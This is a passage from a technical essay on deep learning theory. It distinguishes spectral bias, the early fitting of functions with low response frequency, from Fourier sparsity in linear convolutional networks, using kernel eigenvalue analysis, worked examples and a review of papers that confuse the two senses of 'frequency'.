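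Rahaman and colleagues proved that, with d input dimensions, the amplitude falls as 1/k^(d+1) in almost every direction, but may fall only as 1/k² in directions perpendicular to the creases. The constant multiplying these rates is at most the number of flat pieces times the steepest slope, which is at most the product of the layers' weight norms. Gradient descent increases those norms gradually, so large high-frequency components can appear only later in training. In the experiment with ten sine waves, the weight norms did grow as the network fitted the higher frequencies.

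Xu and colleagues proved a related result for networks with one hidden layer and smooth tanh activations instead of ReLUs. The Fourier transform of tanh(wx) at frequency k decays exponentially in k/|w|, so when the weights are small, a low frequency in the error produces a much larger gradient than a high one. For any two frequencies the network has not yet fitted, this holds for all but an exponentially small fraction of small weight settings.

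Both arguments rely on the weights being small or growing slowly. They explain why a fast wave is hard to produce early in training, but not how long the network will take to learn one.

### A separate rate for each pattern of error

The kernel account does give such an estimate. Let u be the list of the network's outputs on the training images, y the list of labels, and r = y − u the list of errors. With squared-error loss (half the sum of the squared errors), a gradient step of size η changes the weights by η Σⱼ rⱼ∇uⱼ, where ∇uⱼ is the gradient of the j-th output with respect to the weights. If the step is small, this changes the output on image i by

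η Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ rⱼ, with Hᵢⱼ = ⟨∇uᵢ, ∇uⱼ⟩.

Hᵢⱼ measures how much a weight change that raises the output on image j also raises the output on image i. In a very wide network, the weights move so little during training that H stays nearly constant. Its entries then come from a fixed function of two inputs, the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. The kernel depends only on the architecture and how the weights are initialised.

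Each step therefore replaces r by r − ηHr. If v is an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ, the part of the error along v is multiplied by 1 − ηλ at each step, so a fraction (1 − ηλ)^t remains after t steps. The parts shrink independently, and their relative speeds do not depend on their size. This fits Rahaman and colleagues' finding that larger amplitudes did not change the order of learning.

Two training inputs are enough to see why slow patterns have large eigenvalues. Suppose the inputs lie close together, so that raising the output on one raises it almost as much on the other:

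H = [1, 0.9; 0.9, 1].

The pattern (1, 1), in which both errors have the same sign, has eigenvalue 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. The pattern (1, −1), in which the error changes sign between neighbours, has eigenvalue 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. With η = 0.1 this gives:

| Pattern of error | Eigenvalue | Factor per step | Steps to fall by a factor of ten | Remaining after 11 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.9 | 0.81 | 11 | 10% |
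| (1, −1) | 0.1 | 0.99 | 230 | 90% |

If the labels are 1 and 0 and the outputs start at zero, the outputs after 11 steps are about 0.50 and 0.40. The network has learned the average of the two labels but almost nothing about their difference. It needs about 200 more steps to tell the two inputs apart with reasonable accuracy.

In *Gradient Descent as a Shrinkage Operator for Spectral Bias*, Lucey (2025) uses the same calculation to find how many components a given amount of training retains. The network has one input, one hidden layer and fixed hidden units. After q steps at learning rate α, gradient descent has fitted a fraction 1 − exp(−αqλ) of a component with eigenvalue λ, so the learning rate and number of steps matter only through their product. If the learning rate is one divided by the largest eigenvalue, 100 steps fit at least 63% of every component whose eigenvalue is at least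 a hundredth of the largest. The cut-off is gradual, and many components remain partly fitted.

### Which patterns have large eigenvalues?

The eigenvectors depend on the training inputs as well as on the network. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, worked them out for very wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer and inputs spread evenly around a circle. There the eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves. Up to a factor that all frequencies above zero share, the eigenvalue of a wave with k cycles is

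- 1/(π²k²) for odd k from 3 upwards
- (k² + 1)/(π²(k² − 1)²) for even k, which is close to 1/(π²k²) when k is large

The time a network takes to learn a wave is inversely proportional to the wave's eigenvalue, so it grows roughly as k², where k is the number of cycles. A wave with 15 cycles takes about 25 times as long to learn as a wave with 3.

Basri and colleagues checked this prediction on networks that the theory does not cover. For each of many frequencies k, they trained a network on a single wave until the error fell to 5% of its initial value. Learning time grew as a power of k, with an exponent of 1.94 in a network with five hidden layers and 2.11 in a ten-layer network with skip connections. For a classification task with cross-entropy loss, the exponent was 2.34. On the surface of an ordinary sphere, where the theory predicts an exponent of roughly 3, the measured exponents were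 between 2.7 and 3.1.

These formulas assume that each hidden unit has a bias, a constant added to its weighted sum. Without biases, the eigenvalue of every odd frequency from 3 upwards is zero. Basri and colleagues trained a network without biases, with 2,000 hidden units, on 51 samples of a wave with three cycles. It matched every sample, but with a mixture of even frequencies that differed greatly from the wave between the samples. It could learn a wave with four cycles, so this small change in the architecture made a higher frequency easier to learn than a lower one.

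*Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proved that the components with large eigenvalues converge at the predicted rate for any target function, even one that also has strong, rapidly varying components. Learning only the components with large eigenvalues requires fewer training examples and a narrower network than learning all of them. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the eigenvectors are spherical harmonics, which are the counterparts of sine waves on a sphere, and their degree k corresponds to frequency.

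In high dimensions the eigenvalues can drop very steeply as the degree k rises. If the inputs have D coordinates and D is much larger than k, Cao and colleagues' lower bound on the eigenvalue is of the order of (D − 1)^(−(k−1)). For images with 784 pixels, the bound for degree 4 is about 600,000 times smaller than the bound for degree 2. Real images are not spread evenly over a sphere, however. Cao and colleagues tried three uneven distributions of ten-dimensional inputs, including one with three quarters of the data in one hemisphere. Lower degrees still converged faster, although spherical harmonics were no longer the exact eigenvectors.

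The derivation of the rates still holds for convolutional networks, because it uses nothing about the architecture except H. However, the eigenvectors change, and neither Basri and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues calculated them for convolutions. For example, a network with a single convolutional layer, a nonlinearity and a final weighted sum outputs a sum of terms that each depend on one patch of the image. It can learn a fast wave within a single patch, but not the product of two pixels too far apart for one filter to cover, however slowly that product varies. The order of learning in convolutional networks therefore depends on which pixels a function combines as well as on its response frequency. Deeper networks are less restricted because they combine larger patches.

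Experiments with deeper convolutional networks do show a preference for slowly varying functions. Xu and colleagues measured it in VGG16, and Basri and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST after replacing half of the labels at random. Random labels differ even between very similar images, so they have strong components at high response frequencies. Accuracy on correctly labelled test images first rose sharply, then declined as the network memorised the random labels.

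A more general weakness of the kernel account, which Cao and colleagues acknowledge, is that it describes networks whose weights barely move, while practical networks usually change their internal features a great deal. Basri and colleagues report exponents suggesting that the account's predictions still hold for simple networks and simple data, but they call its relevance to large practical systems an open question.

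### Activation functions that remove the bias

In *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022) replaced the ReLU with the Hat function, which rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and stays there. They analyzed one-dimensional networks with evenly spaced hidden units, in which only the output weights change. With n ReLU units, the largest eigenvalue is about n⁴ times the smallest, or 100 million times for 100 units. With suitably scaled Hat units, the ratio stays bounded however many units there are.

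ReLU networks fit slowly varying functions first because of how their units overlap. Each ReLU unit is active everywhere to one side of its starting point, so neighbouring units respond almost identically, and the network can produce a fast wave only if large weights balance each other precisely. A Hat unit, by contrast, is active only on a short interval, so changing its weight alters the output only there.

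Hong and colleagues trained both kinds of network on Rahaman and colleagues' sum of ten waves. A six-layer ReLU network still had a loss of about 0.001 after 80,000 passes through the data. A Hat network reached 10⁻²² after 800, and its errors fell quickly at all ten frequencies. Part of this gap may come from the initial weights, which were much larger in the Hat network. But Hong and colleagues also trained both kinds of network to reproduce a greyscale picture from pixel coordinates, with initial weights drawn from the same distribution and the same initial learning rate. The Hat network reproduced fine detail that the ReLU network blurred.

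Lucey similarly finds that stopping training early is an effective way to choose which frequencies a network retains only if the activation function is monotonic (never decreasing) or nearly so. With functions such as the Gaussian, which rise and fall, the width of the function controls the frequencies instead.

### Data that make fast functions easy

Basri et al. (2020) showed that networks also learn faster where training examples are denser, according to *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021). Partway through training, the learned function can therefore contain higher frequencies in dense regions than in sparse ones.

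Rahaman and colleagues found a less expected effect of the shape of the data. They placed 1,000 points on a closed curve in the plane, shaped like a flower with L petals. As z goes from 0 to 1, the point travels once around the curve, and its distance from the centre is

‖x‖ = 1 + ½ sin(2πLz).

The network received the two coordinates of the point and had to reproduce a sum of waves in z with frequencies from 20 to 200. On a circle (L = 0), the network showed the usual bias toward low frequencies. As the number of petals, L, grew, the bias weakened and the whole task became easier.

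Spectral bias applies to frequency in input space, so labels that alternate rapidly along a complicated data set need not be hard to learn. For example, the function 2(‖x‖ − 1) varies slowly over the plane, with a slope of only 2, but on a flower-shaped curve with 20 petals it equals sin(2π·20z), which completes 20 cycles along the curve. A network can therefore produce a rapidly varying pattern along the data with a function that varies slowly in input space.

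The data also do not determine the function away from the curve they lie on. In a classification version of the experiment, Rahaman and colleagues trained two networks, identical except for their initial weights, on the 20-petal flower. Both classified nearly every point on the curve correctly but disagreed widely away from it.

### When a faster wave comes first

E, Ma and Wu (2019), in *Machine Learning from a Continuous Viewpoint I*, constructed a model that fits a higher frequency before a lower one. Its output is the sum of many Gaussian bumps of width h on a circle, and training moves the bumps. Moving a bump slightly changes the output in proportion to the bump's slope, and the slope of a wave grows with its frequency. As a result, when the bumps start out evenly spread, the eigenvalue for frequency k is proportional to

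(h²k²/2) · e^(−h²k²/2),

which first rises with k and then falls, with its peak near k = 1.4/h.

With wide bumps (h = 1), every whole-number frequency above 1 lies past the peak, where the eigenvalue falls as frequency rises, and the model fits slow waves first. With h = 0.2, the peak is near k = 7. The eigenvalue for k = 5 is then about 15 times that for k = 1, and in E and colleagues' simulation the wave with five cycles converged first. Because the bumps are smooth, the eigenvalue must still fall towards zero at high enough frequencies, so the reversal affects only the lower part of the spectrum.

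A recent theorem is consistent with both kinds of behaviour. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Frequency Principle for Quantum and Classical Machine Learning*, consider any cut-off frequency λ and ask how much of the decrease in loss comes from frequencies up to λ. Under smoothness conditions on the error, they prove that this share is at least

1 − βλ^(−m)

throughout a stretch of training. Here m depends on how smooth the error is, and β is a constant that does not depend on λ. The result applies to classical networks and to quantum neural networks, which are adjustable circuits on a quantum computer.

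The theorem is very general, but it only guarantees the bias at high cut-offs. If β were 100 and m were 2, it would guarantee nothing at λ = 10 and a share of 99% at λ = 100. It also compares all the frequencies below the cut-off with all those above it and doesn't specify the order within each group, so a network could fit frequency 5 before frequency 1 without contradicting the theorem.

### Response frequencies in modern image classifiers

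Fridovich-Keil and colleagues measured spectral bias in classifiers used in practice. Their first method extends the noise experiment on MNIST to ten classes. For each CIFAR-10 training image x, it shifts part of the label from the correct class to an even mixture of all ten. The size of the shift follows a wave in ‖x‖, so the experimenter controls its response frequency. Comparing the validation loss on clean labels with the loss on labels with the same wave shows whether the network has learned the wave.

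The networks fitted sufficiently slow waves almost at once but never fitted sufficiently fast ones in 250 passes through the data. In one wide network, a wave of intermediate frequency began to show up after about 150 passes. With everything else fixed, wider networks fitted a given frequency more readily.

The first method requires a new training run for every frequency, and it alters the labels. The second method works on any trained classifier. It blends one validation image into another in 50 to 100 equal steps and records the classifier's output probabilities at each step. A one-dimensional DFT of these outputs gives the fraction of their amplitude that lies above a fixed frequency. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues averaged this fraction over 200 pairs of images from each CIFAR-10 class, and over 200 pairs for each combination of two classes.

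As training proceeded, the outputs varied faster along paths between classes and more slowly along paths within a class. The more accurate of the six CIFAR-10 models also had higher frequencies between classes and lower ones within them. More training data, better data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and self-distillation (training a second copy of a network on the first one's outputs) widened the gap between the two frequencies. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues conclude that changes which improve accuracy tend to raise frequencies overall but lower them near examples from each class.

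Spectral bias would lead us to expect the rise between classes, but not the fall within classes if it means that a network adds ever faster components as it trains. The fall makes sense because the target is constant within a class and jumps between classes, so a better fit should lower the measurement within classes and raise it between them. The phrase "in the vicinity of examples" needs some care. Most points on a within-class path are blends of two photographs, so the measurement does not isolate the immediate surroundings of a single image.

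Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also measured ten models on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Between-class frequencies again rose during training, but within-class frequencies fell in some architectures and rose more slowly in others. In ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, the classes with the most varied images had the highest within-class frequencies.

In a further experiment, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues replaced the wave in ‖x‖ with a wave in ⟨x, F⟩, where F is an image of regular stripes. They kept the response frequency fixed and varied the stripes from broad to fine. The network fitted the noise most readily when the stripes had a low but non-zero image frequency. They suggest that this may be because natural images vary more along broad stripes than along fine ones, which gives the network more examples to learn from in those directions. The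 smaller amplitude of fine detail in photographs might also be responsible in some other way, or the preference might come from the convolutional architecture. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

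## Does either result follow from the other?

Neither result implies the other, and linear predictors are the quickest way to see why. If an image x moves a distance t in the direction v, a linear predictor's score becomes

⟨β, x + tv⟩ = ⟨β, x⟩ + t⟨β, v⟩.

When the input moves along a direction v, a linear predictor's score changes at the constant rate ⟨β, v⟩, whether β looks smooth or grainy as a picture. The predictor's Fourier transform over input space is zero everywhere except at k = 0, so all linear predictors have the same response frequency.

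Spectral bias therefore gives no reason to choose between the two predictors for the four-pixel image, x/15 and (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6). Fourier sparsity favors the second, which has one non-zero DFT coefficient, while the first has four. Using steepness as a substitute for response frequency would not help, because the steepest slope of a linear predictor is the length of its weight vector. This is 0.26 for x/15 and 0.33 for the flat predictor, so a preference for gentle slopes would select the less sparse of the two. Nor could it distinguish (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6) from (1/6, −1/6, 1/6, −1/6), which are equally steep but lie at opposite ends of the image-frequency scale.

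Finite data complicate this a little. The transform that Xu and colleagues use sums over training images, so even a linear predictor shows some non-zero response frequencies, because the data cover only part of the space. Suppose the images follow a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation σ along the direction of β. The measured amplitude at frequency k in that direction is then proportional to

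k · e^(−2π²σ²k²),

which peaks at k = 1/(2πσ). A predictor that reads a direction in which images vary ten times as much will seem to have a tenth of the response frequency. But this difference comes from the spread of the data, and a different data set could reverse it.

### Shuffling the pixels

The same conclusion holds for fully connected nonlinear networks. Such a network has no information about which pixels are neighbours. If we shuffle the pixels of every image in the same way, and shuffle the first layer's starting weights to match, every output and every gradient stays the same throughout training. The network therefore fits the same response frequencies in the same order.

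Shuffling the pixels does change the image frequencies. Swapping the second and third pixels turns k = (1, −1, 1, −1) into (1, 1, −1, −1). Its Euclidean length is still 2, but its DFT changes from (0, 0, 2, 0) to (0, 1 − i, 0, 1 + i), which moves it from the highest frequency to the lowest nonzero one. A rule about response frequencies that holds under every shuffle therefore cannot determine which image frequencies the network uses, or how many.

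Spectral bias does not follow from the Fourier-sparsity theorems either. The theorems apply to networks that can only compute linear functions. These networks have no higher response frequencies to learn, so the theorems do not imply anything about the order in which a nonlinear network would learn them.

### The length and the direction of k

Both notions of frequency fit into one picture if we write the wave sin(k·x) as

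sin(|k| · ⟨u, x⟩), where u = k/|k|.

The length |k| is the response frequency, and the direction u is an image with its own DFT. Spectral bias is a bias toward certain values of |k|, whereas Fourier sparsity is a bias toward directions with certain DFTs.

Linear predictors are the limiting case. If we divide the wave by |k| and let |k| shrink to zero, we get

sin(|k| · ⟨u, x⟩) / |k| → ⟨u, x⟩.

The response frequency has disappeared, but the direction remains, along with all its image frequencies.

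Length and direction can vary independently, which gives four combinations of low and high. For a 28 by 28 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, let m(x) be the mean brightness, and let c(x) be the mean after flipping the sign of every second pixel in a checkerboard pattern. m runs from 0 to 1 and c from −0.5 to 0.5, so both have a range of 1.

| Function | Image frequency of u | Length of k | Cycles over the full range |
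|---|---|---|---|
| sin(0.5·m(x)) | Lowest (flat) | 0.018 | 0.08 |
| sin(20·m(x)) | Lowest (flat) | 0.71 | 3.2 |
| sin(0.5·c(x)) | Highest (checkerboard) | 0.018 | 0.08 |
| sin(20·c(x)) | Highest (checkerboard) | 0.71 | 3.2 |

The function sin(20·m(x)) depends only on overall brightness, the smoothest property of an image, but brightening every pixel by 0.16 can take its output from a peak to a trough. The function sin(0.5·c(x)) depends only on the finest pattern the pixels can form, and its output changes by just 0.5 from one extreme of that pattern to the other.

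Spectral bias leads us to expect that a network will fit the two functions with the factor 0.5 before the two with the factor 20, but it does not rank the flat pattern against the checkerboard. A preference for Fourier sparsity would not favor any of the four functions over the others, because the flat pattern and the checkerboard each have a single non-zero DFT coefficient. It would favor both patterns over a single pixel, because when all three are scaled to unit length, the two patterns have a Fourier-ℓ1 norm of 1 and the single pixel has a norm of 28.

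### What wide networks learn first

The kernel account of spectral bias allows a more direct test because it gives a learning speed for every function. For a wide fully connected network with inputs spread evenly over a sphere, Cao and colleagues showed that this speed depends only on the function's degree. Every linear function ⟨β, x⟩ has degree 1, so the network learns the flat pattern and the checkerboard equally fast.

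Geifman, Galun and colleagues (2022) extended the analysis to deep convolutional ReLU networks in *On the Spectral Bias of Convolutional Neural Tangent and Gaussian Process Kernels*. They assumed that each pixel has several channels whose values are scaled to form a unit vector, and found that these networks also learn low response frequencies first.

These results imply that a network whose last layer is fully connected again learns all linear functions at the same speed. The exception is a network that ends by averaging over all positions. Its output stays the same when the image shifts, and the only linear pattern with that property is the flat one, which has the lowest image frequency. Such a network therefore favours the lowest frequency among linear functions because of its shift invariance, and would do so even if it had no spectral bias.

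For nonlinear functions, the spectral bias of a convolutional network can even work against Fourier sparsity. With two channels per pixel, each pixel amounts to an angle θ, and we can compare two waves on four pixels:

- cos(20θ₁), with k = (20, 0, 0, 0)
- cos(10θ₁ + 10θ₂ + 10θ₃ + 10θ₄), with k = (10, 10, 10, 10)

Both vectors have length 20, so the response frequencies are equal. The DFT of the first is (10, 10, 10, 10), which is as far from sparse as possible, and the DFT of the second is (20, 0, 0, 0). Geifman and colleagues' bounds on the learning speed fall as a power of the product of the non-zero entries of k, which is 20 for the first wave and 10,000 for the second. The bounds are too loose to prove which wave is learned first, but when they trained convolutional networks of moderate size on such functions, the number of steps grew roughly as that product to the power 1.3. The network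 should therefore learn the wave that depends on one pixel much sooner, even though its direction is less Fourier-sparse.

The reason is that convolutional networks more easily learn functions that vary with only a few pixels. *Eigenspace Restructuring* (Xiao, 2021) describes a related effect, in which how easily a network learns a function depends on the distance between interacting pixels as well as the function's degree. A fully connected network learns x₀x₈ (degree 2) much more easily than x₆x₇(x₆² − x₇²) (degree 4). Some deep convolutional networks learn both about equally easily, because the pixels in the second function are neighbours.

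### The two results compared

| | Fourier sparsity | Spectral bias |
|---|---|---|
| Object transformed | The weight vector β | The function f, or its error |
| Domain of the transform | Pixel positions within one image | The space of all images |
| What training prefers | Few non-zero DFT coefficients | Low response frequencies |
| Limit or order of learning | The limit: the direction of β after unlimited training | The order in which a network fits parts of its target |
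| Architecture | Linear convolutional networks with full-width filters | Nonlinear networks, both fully connected and convolutional |
| Loss | Exponential; squared error if the starting weights are small | Squared error, cross-entropy and others |
| Is low favoured over high? | No | Usually |

Two entries need a qualification. Spectral bias is a claim about the order in which a network learns frequencies, but Xu and colleagues also conclude that, among the functions that fit the data, a trained network tends to reach one with more of its power at low frequencies. The bias is also weaker with ReLU and other piecewise-linear activation functions, according to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), because their kinks let a network represent functions that are not smooth.

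### Dominant frequencies in linear networks

Image frequencies can have an order of learning as well, and this has led to an apparent contradiction. Pinson, Lenaerts and Ginis (2023), in *Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset*, studied linear networks with one full-width convolution, squared-error loss and small starting weights. Such a network learns the patterns that distinguish the classes one after another, starting with the strongest. In the simplest case, where the patterns share no frequencies, the filter's DFT coefficient ŵⱼ obeys

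rate of growth of |ŵⱼ|² ∝ |ŵⱼ|² · |φ̂ⱼ| · (s − a)

while the network learns a pattern φ. Here s is the strength of the pattern in the data, and a is the strength that the network has learned so far.

In this formula, a coefficient's growth depends on the amplitude |φ̂ⱼ|, and the image frequency j is only a label. The coefficients with the largest amplitudes grow fastest and soon bring a up to s. Growth then stops for all coefficients, including those that have barely started. The filter ends up passing the dominant frequencies of each pattern, whether low or high. When patterns share frequencies, a coefficient that grew during an earlier pattern has a head start in the next. Pinson and colleagues trained such a network on four classes of CIFAR-10 after subtracting the average image, and at every stage the filter was a mixture of a few dominant frequencies.

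They describe this as "seemingly at odds" with spectral bias and leave the exact relation to future work. Separating the length of β from its direction removes the conflict. The dominant frequencies belong to the direction of β, while the response frequency of a linear network stays at zero throughout training. Amplitude also affects the order of learning differently in the two cases. The network that Rahaman and colleagues trained learned the fastest wave last even when that wave had the largest amplitude. Pinson and colleagues' networks learn any frequency first if its amplitude in the images is large enough.

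Pinson and colleagues add that broad distinctions of shape correspond to low image frequencies, and that their networks learn broad distinctions first. On such data, a linear convolutional network will seem biased towards low frequencies, but the bias comes from the content of the images.

### Can one network have both biases?

The best case for a connection is that both results describe implicit biases of gradient descent towards solutions that are simple in some sense. The two biases may also occur together. Gunasekar and colleagues expect nonlinear convolutional networks to have a bias at least related to Fourier sparsity. Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, found signs of such a bias on CIFAR-10, where the input-output weights of nonlinear networks with full-width convolutions had sparser spectra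 than those of fully connected networks. Xu and colleagues observed spectral bias in convolutional networks on the same data set, though with small filters.

We can construct a network in which both biases could appear and see how they would relate. Let a linear convolutional network compute the number ⟨β, x⟩, and let a small ReLU network g turn that number into the output:

f(x) = g(⟨β, x⟩).

The output is constant in directions perpendicular to β, so every frequency vector k in the Fourier transform of f is a multiple of β. The convolutional part sets the direction of k, and for a given β, the ReLU part sets the lengths. Gradient descent might both make β̂ sparse and fit the low-frequency components of g first. Replacing the convolutions with fully connected layers would remove the reason for β̂ to be sparse but leave the ReLU part unchanged. Replacing the ReLUs in g with Hat functions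 would weaken the spectral bias without changing the convolutions. The two parts share a loss, so each could influence how the other trains, but neither bias causes the other.

Some evidence from large models suggests that the two kinds of frequency change together. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, modified CLIP models, which match images to text, to make them compute simpler functions. In the convolutional versions, they replaced the ReLU with a smoother function. They then blended one image into another within a single band of image frequencies and measured how much the output varied along the way. In a version based on ResNet-50, the strongest smoothing reduced sensitivity to the high band from 2.06 to 1.33, but sensitivity to the low band only from 3.28 to 3.22.

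This looks like a link between the two if smoothing lowers response frequencies, but Chang and colleagues also took a measurement closer to response frequency, how much the output varied when they blended whole images, and it stayed at 0.31 or 0.32. They argue that such overall measures are too crude to detect a change in simplicity, and they define simplicity bias as the ratio of low-band to high-band sensitivity. Because this definition makes image frequency part of what "simple" means, the ratio is not independent evidence that functions with low response frequencies rely on low image frequencies.

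The Fourier-sparsity theorem does not explain the shift either, because it predicts no bias toward low or high image frequencies. Chang and colleagues found a similar shift in a vision transformer, which relies mainly on attention between image patches instead of stacked convolutions. As they scaled down the weights of its normalisation layers, the ratio of low-band to high-band sensitivity rose from 2.64 to 3.31.

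## Why are the two results so often confused?

Xu and colleagues warned in 2019 that "frequency" has two meanings, but researchers still confuse them. Five years later, Xilin He and colleagues wrote of "wide misconceptions" in the research community about the two frequencies in *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization*, which studies networks that must classify images of a different kind from those in the training set. They explain that networks fit low response frequencies first, whereas the order for image frequencies depends on the data set. They also say, incorrectly, that earlier work on response frequency dealt with regression and not classification, although Xu and colleagues had trained classifiers with cross-entropy loss on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

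### What different papers mean by the term

Li, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training*, define both kinds of frequency correctly. They then state one principle for both, that networks "often fit target functions from low to high frequencies". In support, they cite work by Wang and colleagues (2020) on how the fine detail in images affects a classifier's performance. But the principle is hard to interpret for image frequency, which is a property of the pictures a classifier labels, not of the target function that assigns the labels.

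Their own experiments concern only image frequency. They study generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The discriminator relied heavily on fine detail, as one would expect given that the generated images differed from real ones most at high image frequencies. A low-to-high rule gives no reason to expect this reliance.

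In *On The Uncertainty Principle of Neural Networks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) move from one meaning of "frequency" to the other in two sentences. They quote the principle that networks tend to fit training data with a low-frequency function, which concerns response frequency, and conclude that high-frequency images are harder for networks to predict. Their network takes an image and outputs a second image, a correction that should make the first easier to classify.

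This conclusion does not follow. For example, a function can output a checkerboard whose contrast equals the mean brightness of the input. The output has the highest possible image frequency, but the function is linear, so its response frequency is zero. Fine detail may still be harder for networks to produce, but response frequency alone does not explain why.

Other researchers use "spectral bias" for a property of a trained classifier. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) measure a model's low-frequency bias by removing all but the lowest frequencies from the test images and dividing the accuracy on the filtered images by the accuracy on the originals. They average this ratio over four cut-offs, from 10% to 40% of the spectrum. To measure high-frequency bias, they remove the low frequencies instead. This definition does not involve the order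 in which a network learns frequencies or the frequencies of the function it computes.

In *Natural Jammers* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues write that models frequently show a spectral bias, meaning a reliance on high image frequencies. Rahaman and colleagues used the term for a preference for low response frequencies, so both the kind of frequency and the direction of the preference have changed. *Natural Jammers* cites, among other works, a 2024 paper by Fang and Xu in support of its claim, but that paper is about the original, response-frequency bias.

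### Networks that store a single picture

The network that learned the photograph of a cameraman is a coordinate network, which here means that it maps pixel positions to brightness. In such networks the two frequencies are the same, so spectral bias does mean that the network learns coarse shapes before fine detail.

To reproduce a checkerboard, a coordinate network must switch between black and white at every pixel, which makes the checkerboard about the hardest picture it could learn. A classifier's output, however, can vary slowly as more of the checkerboard is added to its input image, as sin(0.5·c(x)) does.

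Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, found that standard coordinate networks produce blurred pictures. Their remedy is to replace the position v with a list of waves,

cos(2πbⱼ·v), sin(2πbⱼ·v), for many frequency vectors bⱼ.

The kernel account explains why this works. For each bⱼ, the inner product of the features at two positions v and v′ is

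cos(2πbⱼ·v) cos(2πbⱼ·v′) + sin(2πbⱼ·v) sin(2πbⱼ·v′) = cos(2πbⱼ·(v − v′)),

which falls off faster with distance when bⱼ is large. Take two neighbouring pixels in a row of 256 and a linear model with a single pair of these features. With b = 1, the inner product is 0.9997, so an error that changes sign between the two pixels has an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.9997 = 0.0003. With b = 32, the inner product is 0.71 and the eigenvalue is 0.29. The model then learns the difference between the two pixels nearly a thousand times as fast.

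Tancik and colleagues trained networks on a quarter of the pixels of each picture and tested them on the rest. Randomly chosen frequencies raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of image quality, from 19.3 to 25.6 decibels for photographs and from 18.4 to 30.5 for images of text. These gains correspond to reducing the squared error to about a quarter of its original value for photographs and a sixteenth for text. The typical size of bⱼ has to suit the picture. If it is too small, detail remains blurred, and if it is too large, the network fits the training pixels but predicts the pixels between them poorly.

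Tancik and colleagues saw no benefit from training the frequencies bⱼ along with the weights, because the bⱼ hardly moved from their starting values. *Enriching continuous Lagrange finite element approximation spaces using neural networks* (2025) instead makes the frequencies trainable. Its networks represent solutions of differential equations and use Fourier features when a solution has more than three wavelengths.

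Tancik and colleagues contrast this setting, where coordinates densely fill a region of two or three dimensions, with the usual one in machine learning, where each input is a long list of pixel values and the training examples are sparse. Someone who knows spectral bias mainly from blurred pictures could easily overlook the difference and expect an image classifier to ignore fine detail too.

### The deep image prior

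The deep image prior also produces one picture, coarse shapes first, but for a different reason. A convolutional network receives a fixed array of random noise, and training adjusts its weights until the output matches a given picture, often a corrupted one. Chakrabarty and Maji (2019) showed in *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior* that the network fits the picture's low image frequencies first. Stopping training early therefore filters out fine detail. Since random noise has equal power at all image frequencies and photographs have most of their power at low ones, this removes much of the noise in a noisy photograph and keeps most of the photograph itself.

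*On Measuring and Controlling the Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior* (2021) measures each band of image frequencies and reports the same order in several versions of the network. The networks also reproduced the low bands most accurately.

The network receives only one input, so these experiments don't show how its output would change if the input changed. The frequencies are those of the output image. We can still use the kernel calculation if we define H over pairs of output pixels instead of pairs of training images. Neighbouring output pixels depend on overlapping patches of the noise, so a weight change that brightens one tends to brighten the other. Slowly varying errors then have larger eigenvalues than rapidly varying ones, as they do in a coordinate network, but here this results from the way a convolutional network builds an image. A classifier outputs a score, which has no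 image frequencies.

### The power spectrum of the data

Image classifiers can also learn low image frequencies first because of the images themselves. Even linear regression, which has a single layer of weights and no convolution, shows this effect.

Let β* be the linear predictor with the smallest mean squared error on the training data, and let e = β − β* be the current error in the weights. The gradient of half the mean squared error is the average of ⟨e, x⟩x over the images. Its DFT coefficient at frequency m is therefore the average of

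Σₙ êₙ · conj(x̂ₙ) · x̂ₘ,

where conj denotes the complex conjugate.

Suppose that the data are shift-invariant, so that moving a picture sideways by one pixel, with wrap-around, gives a picture that is just as common. The shift multiplies x̂ₘ by e^(2πi·m/D), and so it multiplies conj(x̂ₙ)·x̂ₘ by e^(2πi·(m−n)/D). But it cannot change the average of this product over the data. When m and n differ, the average must therefore be zero. Only the term with n = m remains, and a gradient step of size η replaces

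êₘ by (1 − ηPₘ)·êₘ,

where Pₘ is the average of |x̂ₘ|², the power of the data at image frequency m. The error at each frequency shrinks independently, at a rate set by that power.

The four-pixel image x = (3.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5) and its three shifted copies form a shift-invariant data set. Since x̂ = (3, 1, 2, 1), the powers are 9, 1, 4 and 1. For x′ = (3.5, −0.5, 1.5, −0.5) and its shifts, they are 4, 1, 9 and 1. With η = 0.1, five steps give:

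| Pattern | Power, shifts of x | Error left | Power, shifts of x′ | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 9 | 0.001% | 4 | 8% |
| Slow wave | 1 | 59% | 1 | 59% |
| Fastest | 4 | 8% | 9 | 0.001% |

The model learns the slow wave last on both data sets, and on the second it learns the fastest pattern first, so it doesn't learn frequencies in order from low to high on either one.

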